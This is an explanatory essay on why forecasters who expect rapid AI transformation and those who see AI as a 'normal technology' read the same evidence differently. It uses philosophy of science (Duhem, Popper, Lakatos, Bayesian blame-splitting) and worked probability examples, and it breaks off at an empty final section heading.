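# How rival views of AI's future explain the same evidence

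## Two views of AI's future and the assumptions that protect them

Forecasters looking at much the same evidence disagree about how fast artificial intelligence (AI) will change the world. Some expect AI to automate AI research within a few years and transform the world soon afterwards. Others expect a technology on the scale of electricity or the internet, with effects that arrive over decades. New benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI systems), productivity statistics and investment figures appear all the time, but people on both sides usually keep their views.

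Both views rely on supporting assumptions to explain evidence that seems to count against them. Someone who thinks AI is very capable can attribute a flat productivity figure to firms adopting new tools slowly, while someone who expects gradual change can attribute a spectacular test score to a flaw in the test. These explanations may well be true, but they make it hard to settle the argument with any one observation.

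For example, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a chart in 2026 showing the share of its research and development (R&D) tasks that AI handled at each of several levels of automation. Two analyses accepted the figures but drew different conclusions. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) extended the trend and projected a "superhuman AI researcher" in late 2027, meaning AI so good that a company would rather keep it than the world's best human research team working without AI. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, in a note of September 2026, saw no sign in the chart that anyone was close to an explosion of AI capability. He argued that handing a task to AI is some way short of automating a whole process, and that automating a process does not necessarily speed up progress.

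### The fast-transformation view

The best-known statement of the fast-transformation view is the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025). It predicts that superhuman AI will have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, in steps of a few months, and its chain of reasoning starts with events inside the company.

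OpenBrain trains models that are especially good at AI research and uses them to develop its next models. By early 2026 its algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to bigger computers) is 50% faster than it would be without AI help. By January 2027 the rate has tripled. In March 2027 the company has a superhuman coder and runs 200,000 copies of it, equal to 50,000 of the best human programmers working at thirty times human speed. This workforce raises the rate of algorithmic progress only fourfold, because other parts of research become bottlenecks. The overall rate of progress only about doubles, since roughly half of past progress came from larger computers. But the automated coders can now build training exercises for skills the AI still lacks, such as research taste, the judgment about which experiments are worth running. The improved AI then does better research, which produces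 still better AI, in a loop called recursive self-improvement.

Eli Lifland, one of the scenario's writers, describes the rest of the chain in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In about a year, the loop takes AI from automated coding to superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best humans at every cognitive task. An "industrial explosion" follows in 2028 and 2029. AIs direct people to build robots, the robots build factories that make more robots, and the United States and China set aside special zones where this economy can grow freely. By 2030 the AIs effectively run everything.

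An obvious objection is that computing power limits AI research, while regulation and the time it takes to build factories limit everything downstream. Together these limits suggest a feedback cycle lasting decades. The blogger Scott Alexander, another of the scenario's writers, responds to the first limit in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*. He argues that cleverer researchers get more out of the same computers, and that about half of the growth in AI since 2020 came from such gains.

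In AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the scenario's team argue that the adopters who matter most are the AI companies themselves, followed by governments and the military, so slow adoption elsewhere does not break this chain. AI companies face little regulation, know how to use AI, and already use their latest models. The team expect that once these companies have superintelligence, it will help remove other obstacles, for example by influencing bureaucracies to cut red tape.

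The scenario's early years are fairly ordinary. Its AI agents of 2025 bungle simple errands, and in late 2026 procurement rules delay the Defense Department's use of AI. The team treat the loop as fundamental, and their view does not depend on the year in the title. Lifland describes 2027 as close to the team's most likely year when they published. The three main writers' median estimates, the dates by which they thought the event as likely as not, were later, between 2028 and 2031.

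### The normal-technology view

Two weeks after *AI 2027* came out, Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out a rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a "normal" technology can still have very large effects. They use the phrase to describe current AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to prescribe how people should treat it. They predict that transformative economic and social effects will take decades.

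Their chain runs from invention through innovation to diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and society. In a law professor's example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, creating the next version of a large language model is invention, using the model to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool en masse is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, divide diffusion further. Individuals have to learn new habits, which happens slowly but fairly predictably. Organizations and laws then have to change, and that can stall for a very long time. Air traffic control still runs on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from the delay is obvious.

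On this view, each stage has its own speed limit, and improving the AI does not remove most of these limits because they lie outside it. The original essay contrasts AlphaZero, a program that mastered games in hours by playing against itself, with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because safety restricted how far each round of testing could go beyond the last. The AI Futures Project reply that human teenagers learn to drive in a few months. They attribute the two decades to AI's inefficient use of data, which could improve, and they see no reason for that improvement to stop at the human level. The two sides disagree about whether the world or the AI itself limits how fast it learns, which is close to the center of the dispute.

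Recursive self-improvement therefore matters much less to Narayanan and Kapoor than to their opponents. They think the AI community is nowhere near achieving it, but their main argument does not depend on this. Even if AI could improve its own design, they say, that would not overcome bottlenecks in the outside world. But they concede in a footnote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that achieving recursive self-improvement would make this more likely.

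This view has changed little as models have improved. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still hold that human and organizational change will do more than capabilities to determine how fast AI has an impact. In medicine, for example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask whether drug testing itself can become faster.

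### Capability sceptics

Capability sceptics hold a third position. They think current AI methods are far less able than they appear, and many expect progress to stall. In their view, the models' limits are enough to explain slow economic effects, because there is little capability for the economy to adopt.

People often file Narayanan and Kapoor under this heading, perhaps because of the word "normal" and the name of their earlier project, *AI Snake Oil*. They reject the label. Interest in their essay surged after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and many users found it disappointing. Narayanan and Kapoor called the surge "strange". They predict slow change because they expect AI's effects to be gradual even if capabilities advance quickly, "not because capabilities will hit a wall". They wrote that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough the next day should change anyone's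 mind about their view.

Different evidence would therefore count against each position. A year of rapid gains in model capabilities would be hard for a capability sceptic to explain, but it is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Doubt about recursive self-improvement is narrower than either position. Naam (2026) expresses this doubt in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, and a reader could share it while thinking that present models are highly capable.

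### Core claims and auxiliary hypotheses

A core claim is the central thesis that a camp protects when one of its predictions fails. The fast-transformation view's core claim is that AI will probably automate AI research and then transform the world within years to a decade or so. The normal-technology view's core claim is that human and organizational change will set the pace of AI's effects.

Neither claim mentions a productivity rate or a test score, so neither predicts one without help. The help comes from auxiliary hypotheses, which are supporting assumptions that people need in order to get a prediction about a particular observation out of a general theory. Take the claim that AI is very capable. It might seem to predict a jump in productivity. But it does so only if firms adopt AI quickly, and only if the official statistics record the gains when they happen. Written out, the reasoning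 is:

- *If* AI is very capable, *and* firms adopt it quickly, *and* the statistics record the gains, *then* measured productivity jumps.
- Measured productivity does not jump.
- *Therefore* at least one of the three assumptions is false.

The conclusion does not identify which assumption is false. AI may be weak, firms may be slow, or the statistics may lag, and more than one of these may be true. In the early twentieth century, the French physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment in physics tests a group of hypotheses together, so a failed prediction shows that at least one is false, but not which one. The American philosopher W. V. Quine later extended the idea to knowledge in general.

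Some people once objected that if the Earth moved, birds would shoot off into the sky when they let go of a branch, which they did not. The Earth does move, and the objectors were wrong about how bodies behave on a moving surface. A person who defended the Earth's motion by questioning the physics of the day was right to use this auxiliary hypothesis.

Every test of a general claim needs auxiliary hypotheses, so using one is not a sign of bad faith. If a prediction fails, logic alone doesn't determine which hypothesis to give up, although estimates of probability can narrow the choice.

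The same claim can also be auxiliary in one view and central to another. For someone who expects fast transformation, "Firms adopt AI slowly" is an auxiliary hypothesis that explains why little has happened so far. It can turn out false without undermining the idea that AI will automate AI research. For Narayanan and Kapoor, it is close to the core claim. If firms and institutions adopted AI as fast as its abilities grew, little of their view would remain.

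### The search for near-term disagreements

Two camps that disagree this deeply about the future would presumably also disagree about next year. In July 2025, some people from these camps tried to find out where they disagreed, at a workshop on the automation of AI research held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. CSET's report on the workshop, *When AI Builds AI*, describes some observers who see the growing use of AI inside AI companies as evidence that full automation is on the way, and others who see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

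Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, attended, as did Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini. Over two days, the participants tried to find strongly held near-term disagreements but failed, which surprised all three. CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) also records "unexpected consensus" alongside some real disagreements.

Carlini then brought the two camps together and drafted a joint statement of their shared views from his conversations with them. Asterisk published it in November 2025 as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Its signatories agree that AI will be at least as big a deal as the internet, and that it will behave broadly like a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives. They define strong AGI as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top humans at virtually everything. They also agree that if strong AGI were developed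 and deployed within the next decade, it would not be normal at all.

The two camps agreed that most existing benchmarks would probably soon "saturate", with AI matching or beating human experts on them, possibly by 2027 or 2028. Yet none of the signatories would be very surprised if AI in late 2029 still could not reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website. Strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and in early 2029 the world would look much as it did in 2025, with most people still in work and AI not yet able to discover new science independently. The *AI 2027* writers agreed to these last forecasts "only barely". On policy, both camps agreed, among other things, that nobody should give current AI control of critical systems and that a secret explosion of AI capability would be dangerous.

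Because of this overlap, the argument depends heavily on auxiliary hypotheses. Suppose a model beats human experts on a test of software engineering and then fails to book a flight. Both camps said in advance that they expected this sort of result, so it does little to separate them until somebody adds an assumption about what it means. Narayanan and Kapoor add the assumption that such benchmarks have poor construct validity. That is, the tests do not measure the ability people take them to measure, so a top score does not make the job easy to automate. *AI 2027* accepts that a gap exists between scores and real usefulness but considers it smaller. It treats certain tests, such as RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, as important evidence of how close automated AI research is.

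Other attempts to test the two views against each other had similar problems. When the *AI 2027* team asked Narayanan and Kapoor what the world would look like in 2027, they said it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a scenario, saying that such forecasting makes sense only within the other side's view. The *AI 2027* team also invited critics to bet. According to AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, most of the offers amounted to bets on whether an intelligence explosion would happen in 2027 or 2028.

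The overlap has since shrunk. In November 2026 the evaluation group METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that perhaps 80% of the acceleration was due to AI. Largely because of this, Lifland and colleagues now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, and put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. These forecasts are far from the joint statement. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that a naive extrapolation, with the acceleration compounding, would bring superintelligence within a year.

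Kapoor and colleagues published their position on the same day as Lifland and colleagues. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. So the camps now differ about 2027 as well as 2040, but they still need assumptions to draw conclusions from results. METR noted that much of the confidential evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations.

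The table lists the main explanations. Some come from one camp and others from several, and the same explanation can protect different claims.

| The surprise | The explanation offered | Who uses it | What it protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models improve quickly but economic statistics barely move | Firms adopt AI slowly, and statistics record the gains late | Fast-transformation camp; for the normal-technology camp, slow adoption is part of the core claim | The claim that AI is very capable and its large effects are still to come |
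| A strong model does badly at a task | Users have not drawn out the ability it has, for want of good prompts, tools or computation | Mainly the fast-transformation camp | The claim that AI is close to automating research |
| Companies spend vast sums on data centers ahead of revenue | Well-informed buyers sincerely expect large returns | Fast-transformation camp | The claim that transformation is near |
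| The same spending | Investors have inflated a bubble | Mainly capability sceptics | The claim that AI is less able than it appears |
| Heads of AI companies predict superintelligence within years | They are promoting their companies | Capability sceptics and some of the normal-technology camp | Low estimates of AI's ability, or the expectation of gradual change |
| Models match experts on hard benchmarks | The questions, or close copies, were in the training data | Mainly capability sceptics | The claim that AI is less able than it appears |
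| The same scores | The benchmark does not measure the real job | Normal-technology camp and capability sceptics | The claim that human work will change slowly, or that AI is weak |
| Models complete long or difficult tasks | They succeed only some of the time, or only where success is easy to check | Normal-technology camp and capability sceptics | The claim that a large gap remains between success on a task and automation of a job |
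| AI speeds up research inside an AI company | The decisive bottlenecks lie outside the AI | Normal-technology camp | The claim that human and organizational change sets the pace |
| A forecast date slips | The date was the most likely year, and the median was always later | Fast-transformation camp | The claim that AI will automate AI research and set off the loop |

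## How to divide blame between a theory and its supporting assumptions

Nineteenth-century astronomers twice tried to rescue Newton's theory of gravity by the same method, succeeding the first time and failing the second. The planet Uranus did not quite follow the orbit calculated from Newton's theory. The calculation relied on the auxiliary hypothesis that astronomers already knew of every body large enough to disturb Uranus. In the mid-1840s Urbain Le Verrier in France and John Couch Adams in England, working separately, kept the theory and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis. They calculated where an unseen planet must be to cause the irregularities, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to the position Le Verrier had predicted.

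Mercury's orbit was irregular too. The point at which the planet comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly more each century than Newton's theory predicts. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, this time inside Mercury's orbit. Several astronomers reported seeing it, and Le Verrier died convinced that it existed, but it does not. Einstein's general theory of relativity later explained the whole excess without an extra planet, so this time the fault was in Newton's theory.

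*How to never be wrong* (Gershman, 2018), a review of how people protect their beliefs, pairs Le Verrier's proposals of Neptune and Vulcan to show that the same method can produce both a discovery and a lasting mistake. Both proposals were reasonable when he made them, since each described a definite object that astronomers could look for. Until the answer is known, a rule for judging auxiliary hypotheses can provide at most a sensible level of confidence, not a guarantee of being right.

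### Popper's rule and Lakatos's programmes

The philosopher Karl Popper accepted that scientists may change an auxiliary hypothesis when a prediction fails, but only if the change makes the whole system easier to refute by adding predictions that could turn out false. A change that doesn't do this is ad hoc, meaning that people adopt it only to save the theory and nothing else supports it.

One of Popper's examples was the ether, a medium that physicists once thought filled space and carried light. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through it and found nothing. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that the ether had an electrical effect of exactly the size needed to hide the motion. Gershman quotes Popper's complaint that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment".

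Popper's rule allows both Neptune and Vulcan, because each proposal exposed Newton's theory to a new test. The rule is less helpful after a test fails, since Vulcan's supporters could always reply that the planet was too small, or too close to the Sun's glare, to be sighted reliably.

Imre Lakatos, a colleague of Popper's, judged a series of changes to a theory rather than each change alone. In his account, a research programme has a "hard core" of central theses, which corresponds to a core claim in the AI debate, and a "protective belt" of auxiliary hypotheses, which scientists adjust when predictions fail. The programme is progressive if the adjustments keep producing new predictions, some of which are confirmed, and degenerating if they only accommodate known results. By this standard, proposing Neptune was a progressive change and proposing Vulcan was not, although Newton's theory kept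 succeeding elsewhere.

Lakatos set no deadline for giving up on a programme, as his friend and critic Paul Feyerabend pointed out. A degenerating programme can recover, so Lakatos thought scientists could reasonably stay with one if they were honest about the risk. The case of Mercury shows why he was reluctant to name a date. Le Verrier proposed an unseen planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit in 1859, but the correct explanation came from Einstein in 1915. An astronomer who gave up on Newton after ten disappointing years would have been right about the theory but would have had no replacement. *The Duhem Problem* (2018), a thesis chapter on these debates, makes the general point that awkward evidence can challenge a ruling theory without supplying an alternative.

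More damagingly, Lakatos also accepted that scientists can defend any hard core "progressively" if they choose suitable auxiliary hypotheses, according to *Duhem, Kuhn, and Bayes* (Mayo, 1996). His distinction therefore describes a programme's record well, but it doesn't identify which assumption is false when a particular prediction fails.

### Dividing the blame by probability

Bayesian philosophers treat belief as a matter of degree, so they can divide the blame for a failed prediction among several assumptions. A person starts with a prior probability for each claim, which is their confidence before the observation. Bayes' rule then raises the probability of claims that made the observation likely and lowers the probability of claims that made it unlikely. The results are called posterior probabilities, and they are the confidence the person should have after the observation.

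Colin Howson and Peter Urbach worked through a case from chemistry in *Scientific Reasoning* (1989). In 1815 William Prout suggested that the atomic weight of every element was a whole-number multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's should then have been 36, but chemists measured 35.83. Prout and his ally Thomas Thomson kept the hypothesis and blamed the measurements.

Howson and Urbach gave Prout's hypothesis a prior of 0.9, and gave 0.6 to the auxiliary hypothesis that the measurements were accurate enough to test it. If both were true, nobody could have measured 35.83, so the observation rules out that combination and leaves three others. We can plausibly assume that the measured value is twice as likely if Prout was right and the measurements were poor as it is if Prout was wrong, because poor measurements of a true whole number would tend to fall near it.

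| Combination | Prior probability | Relative likelihood of measuring 35.83 | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prout right, measurements accurate | 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 | 0 | 0 |
| Prout right, measurements poor | 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Prout wrong, measurements accurate | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 | 1 | 0.06 |
| Prout wrong, measurements poor | 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.04 | 1 | 0.04 |

The products add up to 0.82. Prout's hypothesis is true in 0.72 of that total, so its posterior probability is 0.72 ÷ 0.82, or about 0.88. The measurements are accurate in only 0.06 of the total, so the posterior probability that they are accurate is about 0.07. *The Duhem Problem* reports these figures from Howson and Urbach. A single bad result has barely lowered the probability of the theory but has made the auxiliary hypothesis very unlikely. With a prior of 0.7 for Prout's hypothesis, the posteriors are 0.65 for the hypothesis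 and 0.21 for the accuracy of the measurements, so most of the blame still goes to the measurements.

But Prout was wrong, because chlorine is a mixture of two kinds of atom with different weights, and its average weight is not a whole number. Chemists on the European continent had doubted the hypothesis from the start. If one of them had given it a probability of 0.2 and agreed with Prout about everything else, the same calculation would have left the hypothesis at 0.17 and the accuracy of the measurements at 0.5, and both chemists would have reasoned correctly from their starting probabilities.

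### Why the rival theories matter

Howson and Urbach were following Jon Dorling, who in 1979 had analysed the observation that the Moon appeared to be speeding up very slowly in its orbit. Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated that Newton's theory predicted this, and astronomers celebrated. Adams later found a mistake in Laplace's calculation, which meant that the theory did not match the observation. Astronomers treated this as a minor embarrassment and gave up the auxiliary hypothesis that tidal friction was too weak to matter. Tidal friction slows the Earth's rotation, which makes the Moon seem to speed up.

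Dorling gave Newton's theory a prior probability of 0.9 and the auxiliary hypothesis 0.6. The failure lowered the theory's probability only to 0.8976, but it lowered the auxiliary hypothesis's to 0.003. If Laplace's calculation had been right, the same observation would have raised the theory's probability to 0.996. So astronomers could consistently treat the success as important and the failure as trivial.

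Dorling (1982), in *Further Illustrations of the Bayesian Solution of Duhem's Problem*, found that the higher starting probability of Newton's theory mattered much less to its survival than the 1979 analysis had suggested. With the priors reversed, at 0.6 for the theory and 0.9 for the auxiliary hypothesis, the posteriors are 0.56 and 0.07, so the auxiliary hypothesis still takes nearly all the blame.

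Newton's theory escaped blame because almost none of its serious rivals predicted the Moon's acceleration either. Dorling estimated that only about 2% of the rivals, weighted by how plausible astronomers found them, would have predicted it. If all the rivals had, Dorling's formula would have lowered the probability of Newton's theory from 0.9 to 0.78.

Dorling thought this made the defence reasonable in much of physics but unreasonable in most of social science, where people can easily find a plausible rival theory that predicts the awkward result. Karl Marx, for example, predicted that workers' living standards would fall under capitalism. They rose, as nearly every rival theory had predicted. Marx's followers could add an assumption, such as one about the growing power of workers, but the failed prediction still badly damaged the theory.

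Disputes about AI resemble the Marx case more than the Moon case, because capability sceptics expected flat productivity figures anyway.

### An invented example about AI and productivity

Three statements, with made-up probabilities, are enough to show how the reasoning applies to AI:

- T: AI can already do much office work.
- A: Firms adopt it fast.
- E: The official figures show little productivity gain.

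If T and A are both true, so that AI can do the work and firms adopt it quickly, a flat figure would be very surprising, so let its probability be 0.05. If AI can do the work but firms are slow to adopt it, let the probability be 0.7. If AI can't do the work, the figure will probably stay flat however eagerly firms buy it, so let the probability be 0.9. Assume also that A is independent of T, so learning whether AI is capable would not change anyone's estimate of how fast firms adopt it.

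Suppose that people put the probability of fast adoption at 0.3. The probability of a flat figure if AI is capable is then an average over fast and slow adoption:

P(E|T) = (0.3 × 0.05) + (0.7 × 0.7) = 0.505

The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the rival is true. Here it is 0.505 ÷ 0.9, or 0.56. Multiplying the odds someone gave a hypothesis before the observation by this ratio gives their updated odds. A believer who gives T a probability of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1 in its favour. The flat figure lowers those odds to about 2.24 to 1, or a probability of 0.69. A doubter's probability falls from 0.2 to 0.12.

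Now suppose everyone had given fast adoption a probability of 0.9. P(E|T) drops to 0.115 and the likelihood ratio to 0.13, so the believer's probability for T falls from 0.8 to 0.34. The productivity figure and everyone's prior opinion of AI's ability are the same as before, but the figure counts far more against T because people had been surer that firms would move quickly.

| Probability of fast adoption | Likelihood ratio | Believer falls from 0.80 to | Doubter falls from 0.20 to |
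|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.15 |
| 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.63 | 0.09 |
| 0.7 | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.13 | 0.34 | 0.03 |

A flat figure should also change people's views about firms, the believer's more than the doubter's. If both start with a 0.3 probability of fast adoption, the believer ends at 0.11 and the doubter at 0.27. The believer needs slow adoption to explain the figure, while the doubter can already explain it by AI's limited ability. Two people who disagree only about AI's ability can therefore draw different conclusions about firms from the same statistic.

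A may not be independent of T, because firms might adopt a capable product faster than a poor one. The calculation needs the probability of fast adoption *if AI is capable*, and a believer who thinks good products spread quickly should set it higher than 0.3. The flat figure then counts more heavily against T. Narayanan and Kapoor can reject this step, because they hold that the obstacles to adoption lie mostly in organizations and laws, which better AI would not remove.

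### Why a strong belief can survive many failures

The philosopher Michael Strevens proposed a simpler formula in 2001, which Gershman uses to study ordinary belief. It assumes that a failed prediction affects the theory in only one way, by ruling out the combination of theory and auxiliary hypothesis. In the notation of the AI example:

P(T|E) = P(T) × (1 − P(A|T)) ÷ (1 − P(A|T) × P(T))

Under the formula, a theory with a high prior and a doubtful auxiliary hypothesis loses very little probability. With the believer's prior of 0.8 and a probability of 0.3 for fast adoption, the theory ends up at 0.74, compared with 0.69 in the full calculation. The results differ because the formula only rules out "capable AI and fast adoption". It leaves out that the flat figure was also somewhat more likely if AI is weak (0.9) than if AI is capable and firms are slow to adopt it (0.7).

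Branden Fitelson and Andrew Waterman criticised Strevens on these grounds in 2005, arguing that the simplifying assumption is much stronger than it looks and leaves out a large part of the original problem. Strevens defended the formula as a way to isolate one part of the evidence's effect, which people can combine with its other effects. According to Gershman, Strevens also acknowledged that the formula does not hold when the evidence bears on the theory in other ways, but such cases are probably rare. They are common in arguments about AI, because the rival views usually give the same figure different probabilities. In those arguments, the formula is a useful guide to how much an auxiliary hypothesis can protect a theory, but it shouldn't replace the full calculation.

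Even repeated failures can lower confidence in T slowly. Consider a believer who starts with a confidence of 0.8 in T and 0.3 in fast adoption, and then sees a series of flat productivity reports. If the reports are otherwise independent and firms stay either fast or slow throughout, the believer's confidence in T falls to 0.69, 0.63, 0.57, 0.51 and then 0.44 over the first five reports, and to 0.18 after ten. The first report lowers it the most, because afterwards the believer has largely concluded that firms are slow and so expects more flat reports.

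The result is very different if slow adoption explains a flat figure as well as weak AI does. If a flat figure has a probability of 0.9 under either explanation, the believer's confidence falls to 0.74 after the first report and then stays there. A hundred more flat reports would make no difference, because they are equally likely under both explanations. Nobody in this example has reasoned badly, but only a different kind of evidence could change the believer's confidence further.

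Gershman argues that people's everyday theories often work this way. People have strong prior beliefs, and they prefer explanations that involve few causes and would have made the surprising event almost certain. Even a perfectly rational person with these beliefs and preferences would keep a central belief through a long series of apparent failures.

One of his examples is a 1979 experiment by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper, in which supporters and opponents of the death penalty read the same two invented studies. One study found that the penalty deters crime and the other found that it doesn't. Both groups became more confident in their original views. Later work showed that a consistent reasoner who suspected researchers of bias could do the same, although psychologists usually cite the result as plain irrationality. An unwelcome study makes such a reasoner more suspicious of researchers,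 which strengthens the view they already held.

Gershman calls it an open question whether people are this rational. Wishful thinking could produce the same behaviour. Stubbornness alone is therefore poor evidence of bad reasoning. When a forecaster keeps a view after a bad year, critics need to look at the assumptions that protected it.

### The objection that the starting numbers do all the work

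Mayo thinks the Bayesian account doesn't solve the problem of where to place the blame. If historians find that scientists blamed an auxiliary hypothesis, a Bayesian can choose probabilities that justify the decision, which Mayo compares to a homework assignment. If the probabilities for the theory and the auxiliary hypothesis are swapped, the same rule justifies blaming the theory instead. Deciding where to place the blame therefore depends on deciding which probabilities are correct. The philosopher John Earman agrees that the Bayesian account isn't a solution, though he finds it illuminating as a description.

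Dorling's later analysis answers part of this objection, since its conclusion about the Moon holds even when the priors change a lot. But that conclusion still depends on an estimate of how well rival theories could explain the result, and that estimate needs justification. In the AI example, the division of blame depends almost entirely on the probability of fast adoption.

Mayo instead asks whether the auxiliary hypothesis has passed a severe test, one that it would probably have failed if it were false. If nobody has tested it severely, a failed prediction is no reason to reject either the theory or the auxiliary hypothesis. Dorling's calculation lowered the probability of the claim about tidal friction to 0.003. Mayo objects that the Moon's motion alone did not justify this, and that astronomers needed positive evidence that tidal friction was strong enough to explain the failed prediction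 before they could blame that claim.

Suppose productivity is flat and nobody has good evidence about how firms use AI. Someone who believes AI is capable can fairly say that flat productivity doesn't refute that belief, but they can't conclude that firms are slow to adopt AI, because that would require evidence about firms.

Mayo points out in *Duhem's Problem, the Bayesian Way, and Error Statistics* that scientists do find evidence of where the blame lies. In the 1920s two laboratories disagreed about whether certain atoms gave off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants saw flashes on a screen and Ernest Rutherford's did not. Rutherford's colleague James Chadwick settled the matter by testing Pettersson's assistants, who reported just as many flashes when no particles could have reached the screen.

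*Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) defends Popper's general approach on similar grounds. It argues that auxiliary hypotheses can be tested, and that how they have fared in tests can guide scientists just as well as Bayesian probabilities can. In practice, both approaches lead to much the same advice, which is to seek independent evidence about the auxiliary hypothesis. A Bayesian needs that evidence to set the hypothesis's probability, and a follower of Popper or Mayo needs it to blame the hypothesis at all.

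### Four tests for an explanation

These arguments lead to four tests that help judge how far to rely on an auxiliary hypothesis, but each test can give the wrong answer.

One test is whether anything supports the assumption apart from the surprise it explains. If firms' own records show that few employees use AI, a believer has reason to think fast adoption is unlikely before looking at any productivity figures. But if the only sign of slow adoption is flat productivity, the believer is using the same fact both as evidence of slow adoption and as the result that slow adoption explains.

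This test penalizes true assumptions that nobody has yet been able to check. It can also accept an assumption that is true but has too little effect to matter. For example, good evidence that adoption is slow does not show that it is slow enough to account for the whole shortfall. In the Moon's case, astronomers likewise had to ask both whether tidal friction existed and whether it was strong enough.

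One test is whether the person relied on the assumption before they needed it to explain a surprise. Bayes' rule doesn't depend on when the assumption was stated. But someone who already knows that productivity was flat will find it hard to say honestly how likely they once thought fast adoption was, and the result can depend on that number. A dated statement removes the temptation to adjust it. Narayanan and Kapoor put slow adoption at the centre of their essay in April 2025, so they can't fairly be accused of inventing it to explain later figures.

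A forecaster who lists in advance ten things that might go wrong can use the list to excuse almost any outcome, unless they also say how likely each one is. An explanation offered late can still be true. Astronomers turned to tidal friction only after Adams had found the mistake in Laplace's calculation, and tidal friction does slow the Earth's rotation.

Popper required an added assumption to make a new prediction that could fail, as the assumption of an unseen planet did before Neptune was found. If slow adoption explains a flat national figure, then firms that adopted AI early and used it heavily should show gains before the others do. If they show none, that counts against the explanation. The claim that "adoption takes time", with no amount or date, can't be tested this way.

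Vulcan shows the limits of this test. It was a good prediction, and for a while it seemed to succeed because astronomers sincerely reported seeing the planet. A failed prediction can also mislead, because it depends on supporting assumptions of its own. For instance, firms that adopt AI early might spend their first years reorganizing and show gains only later. Some explanations make no prediction that anyone can check soon, which is a reason to hold them less firmly but doesn't make them false.

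Anyone who uses an assumption to explain away inconvenient evidence should also apply it to evidence that suits them. A doubter who dismisses a jump in productivity because the official statistics are unreliable must also stop citing the flat years in those statistics. If a believer attributes a flat year to slow adoption by firms, they can't then assume fast adoption when predicting the next year.

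Many people fail this test. Gershman describes an experiment in which David Eil and Justin Rao asked people to rank their own intelligence and attractiveness, then gave them feedback. Participants updated roughly as Bayes' rule requires after good news but discounted bad news.

Applying the same rule to good and bad news can still produce effects of different sizes. In the AI example, with fast adoption at 0.3, a flat figure multiplies the odds on T by 0.56, while a large gain would multiply them by almost 5. A large gain would therefore raise the believer's probability from 0.8 to 0.95 and the doubter's from 0.2 to 0.55. This is consistent because the believer already thought a flat figure was more likely. If the believer's two possible final probabilities are weighted by how likely the believer thought each outcome was, they average 0.8, the same as the starting probability. Anyone who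 expects to become more confident whatever the figure turns out to be has made a mistake. As Dorling notes, nobody can design an experiment that will confirm their theory whatever the result.

A consistent person can still be wrong. The believer's and the doubter's odds on T start sixteen times apart and stay that far apart, because both apply the same likelihood ratio to every productivity report.

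## Slow adoption as an explanation for small economic effects

Real US productivity has grown, unlike the flat line in the invented example. Output per hour in nonfarm businesses rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That is respectable growth, but someone who knew only AI's scores on expert-level tests would probably have guessed a higher number.

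Productivity growth also varies a lot. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported growth of 2.8% in the year to the end of 2025, and its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the annual rate at 1.4% in the second quarter of 2026. The rate was 3.6% in the next quarter, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, calculated that growth averaged 2.7% a year from early 2023 to the third quarter of 2025, well above its trend. So productivity has grown fairly fast, but its growth has not clearly sped up as AI improved and more people used it.

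Slow adoption is the usual explanation for AI's small economic effects. People who expect fast transformation add it as an extra assumption to explain those effects away, while Narayanan and Kapoor predicted them because slow adoption is part of their core claim.

However, a correct prediction favours a view only over rivals that predicted something else. *AI 2027* also describes a fairly ordinary economy in 2026. If both camps assigned a probability of 0.9 to growth of about 2%, the likelihood ratio between them is 1, and the growth figure favours neither. It does count against anyone who thought that AI could already do most office work and that firms would adopt it at once, but neither camp defended both claims together.

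### Electric motors and computers

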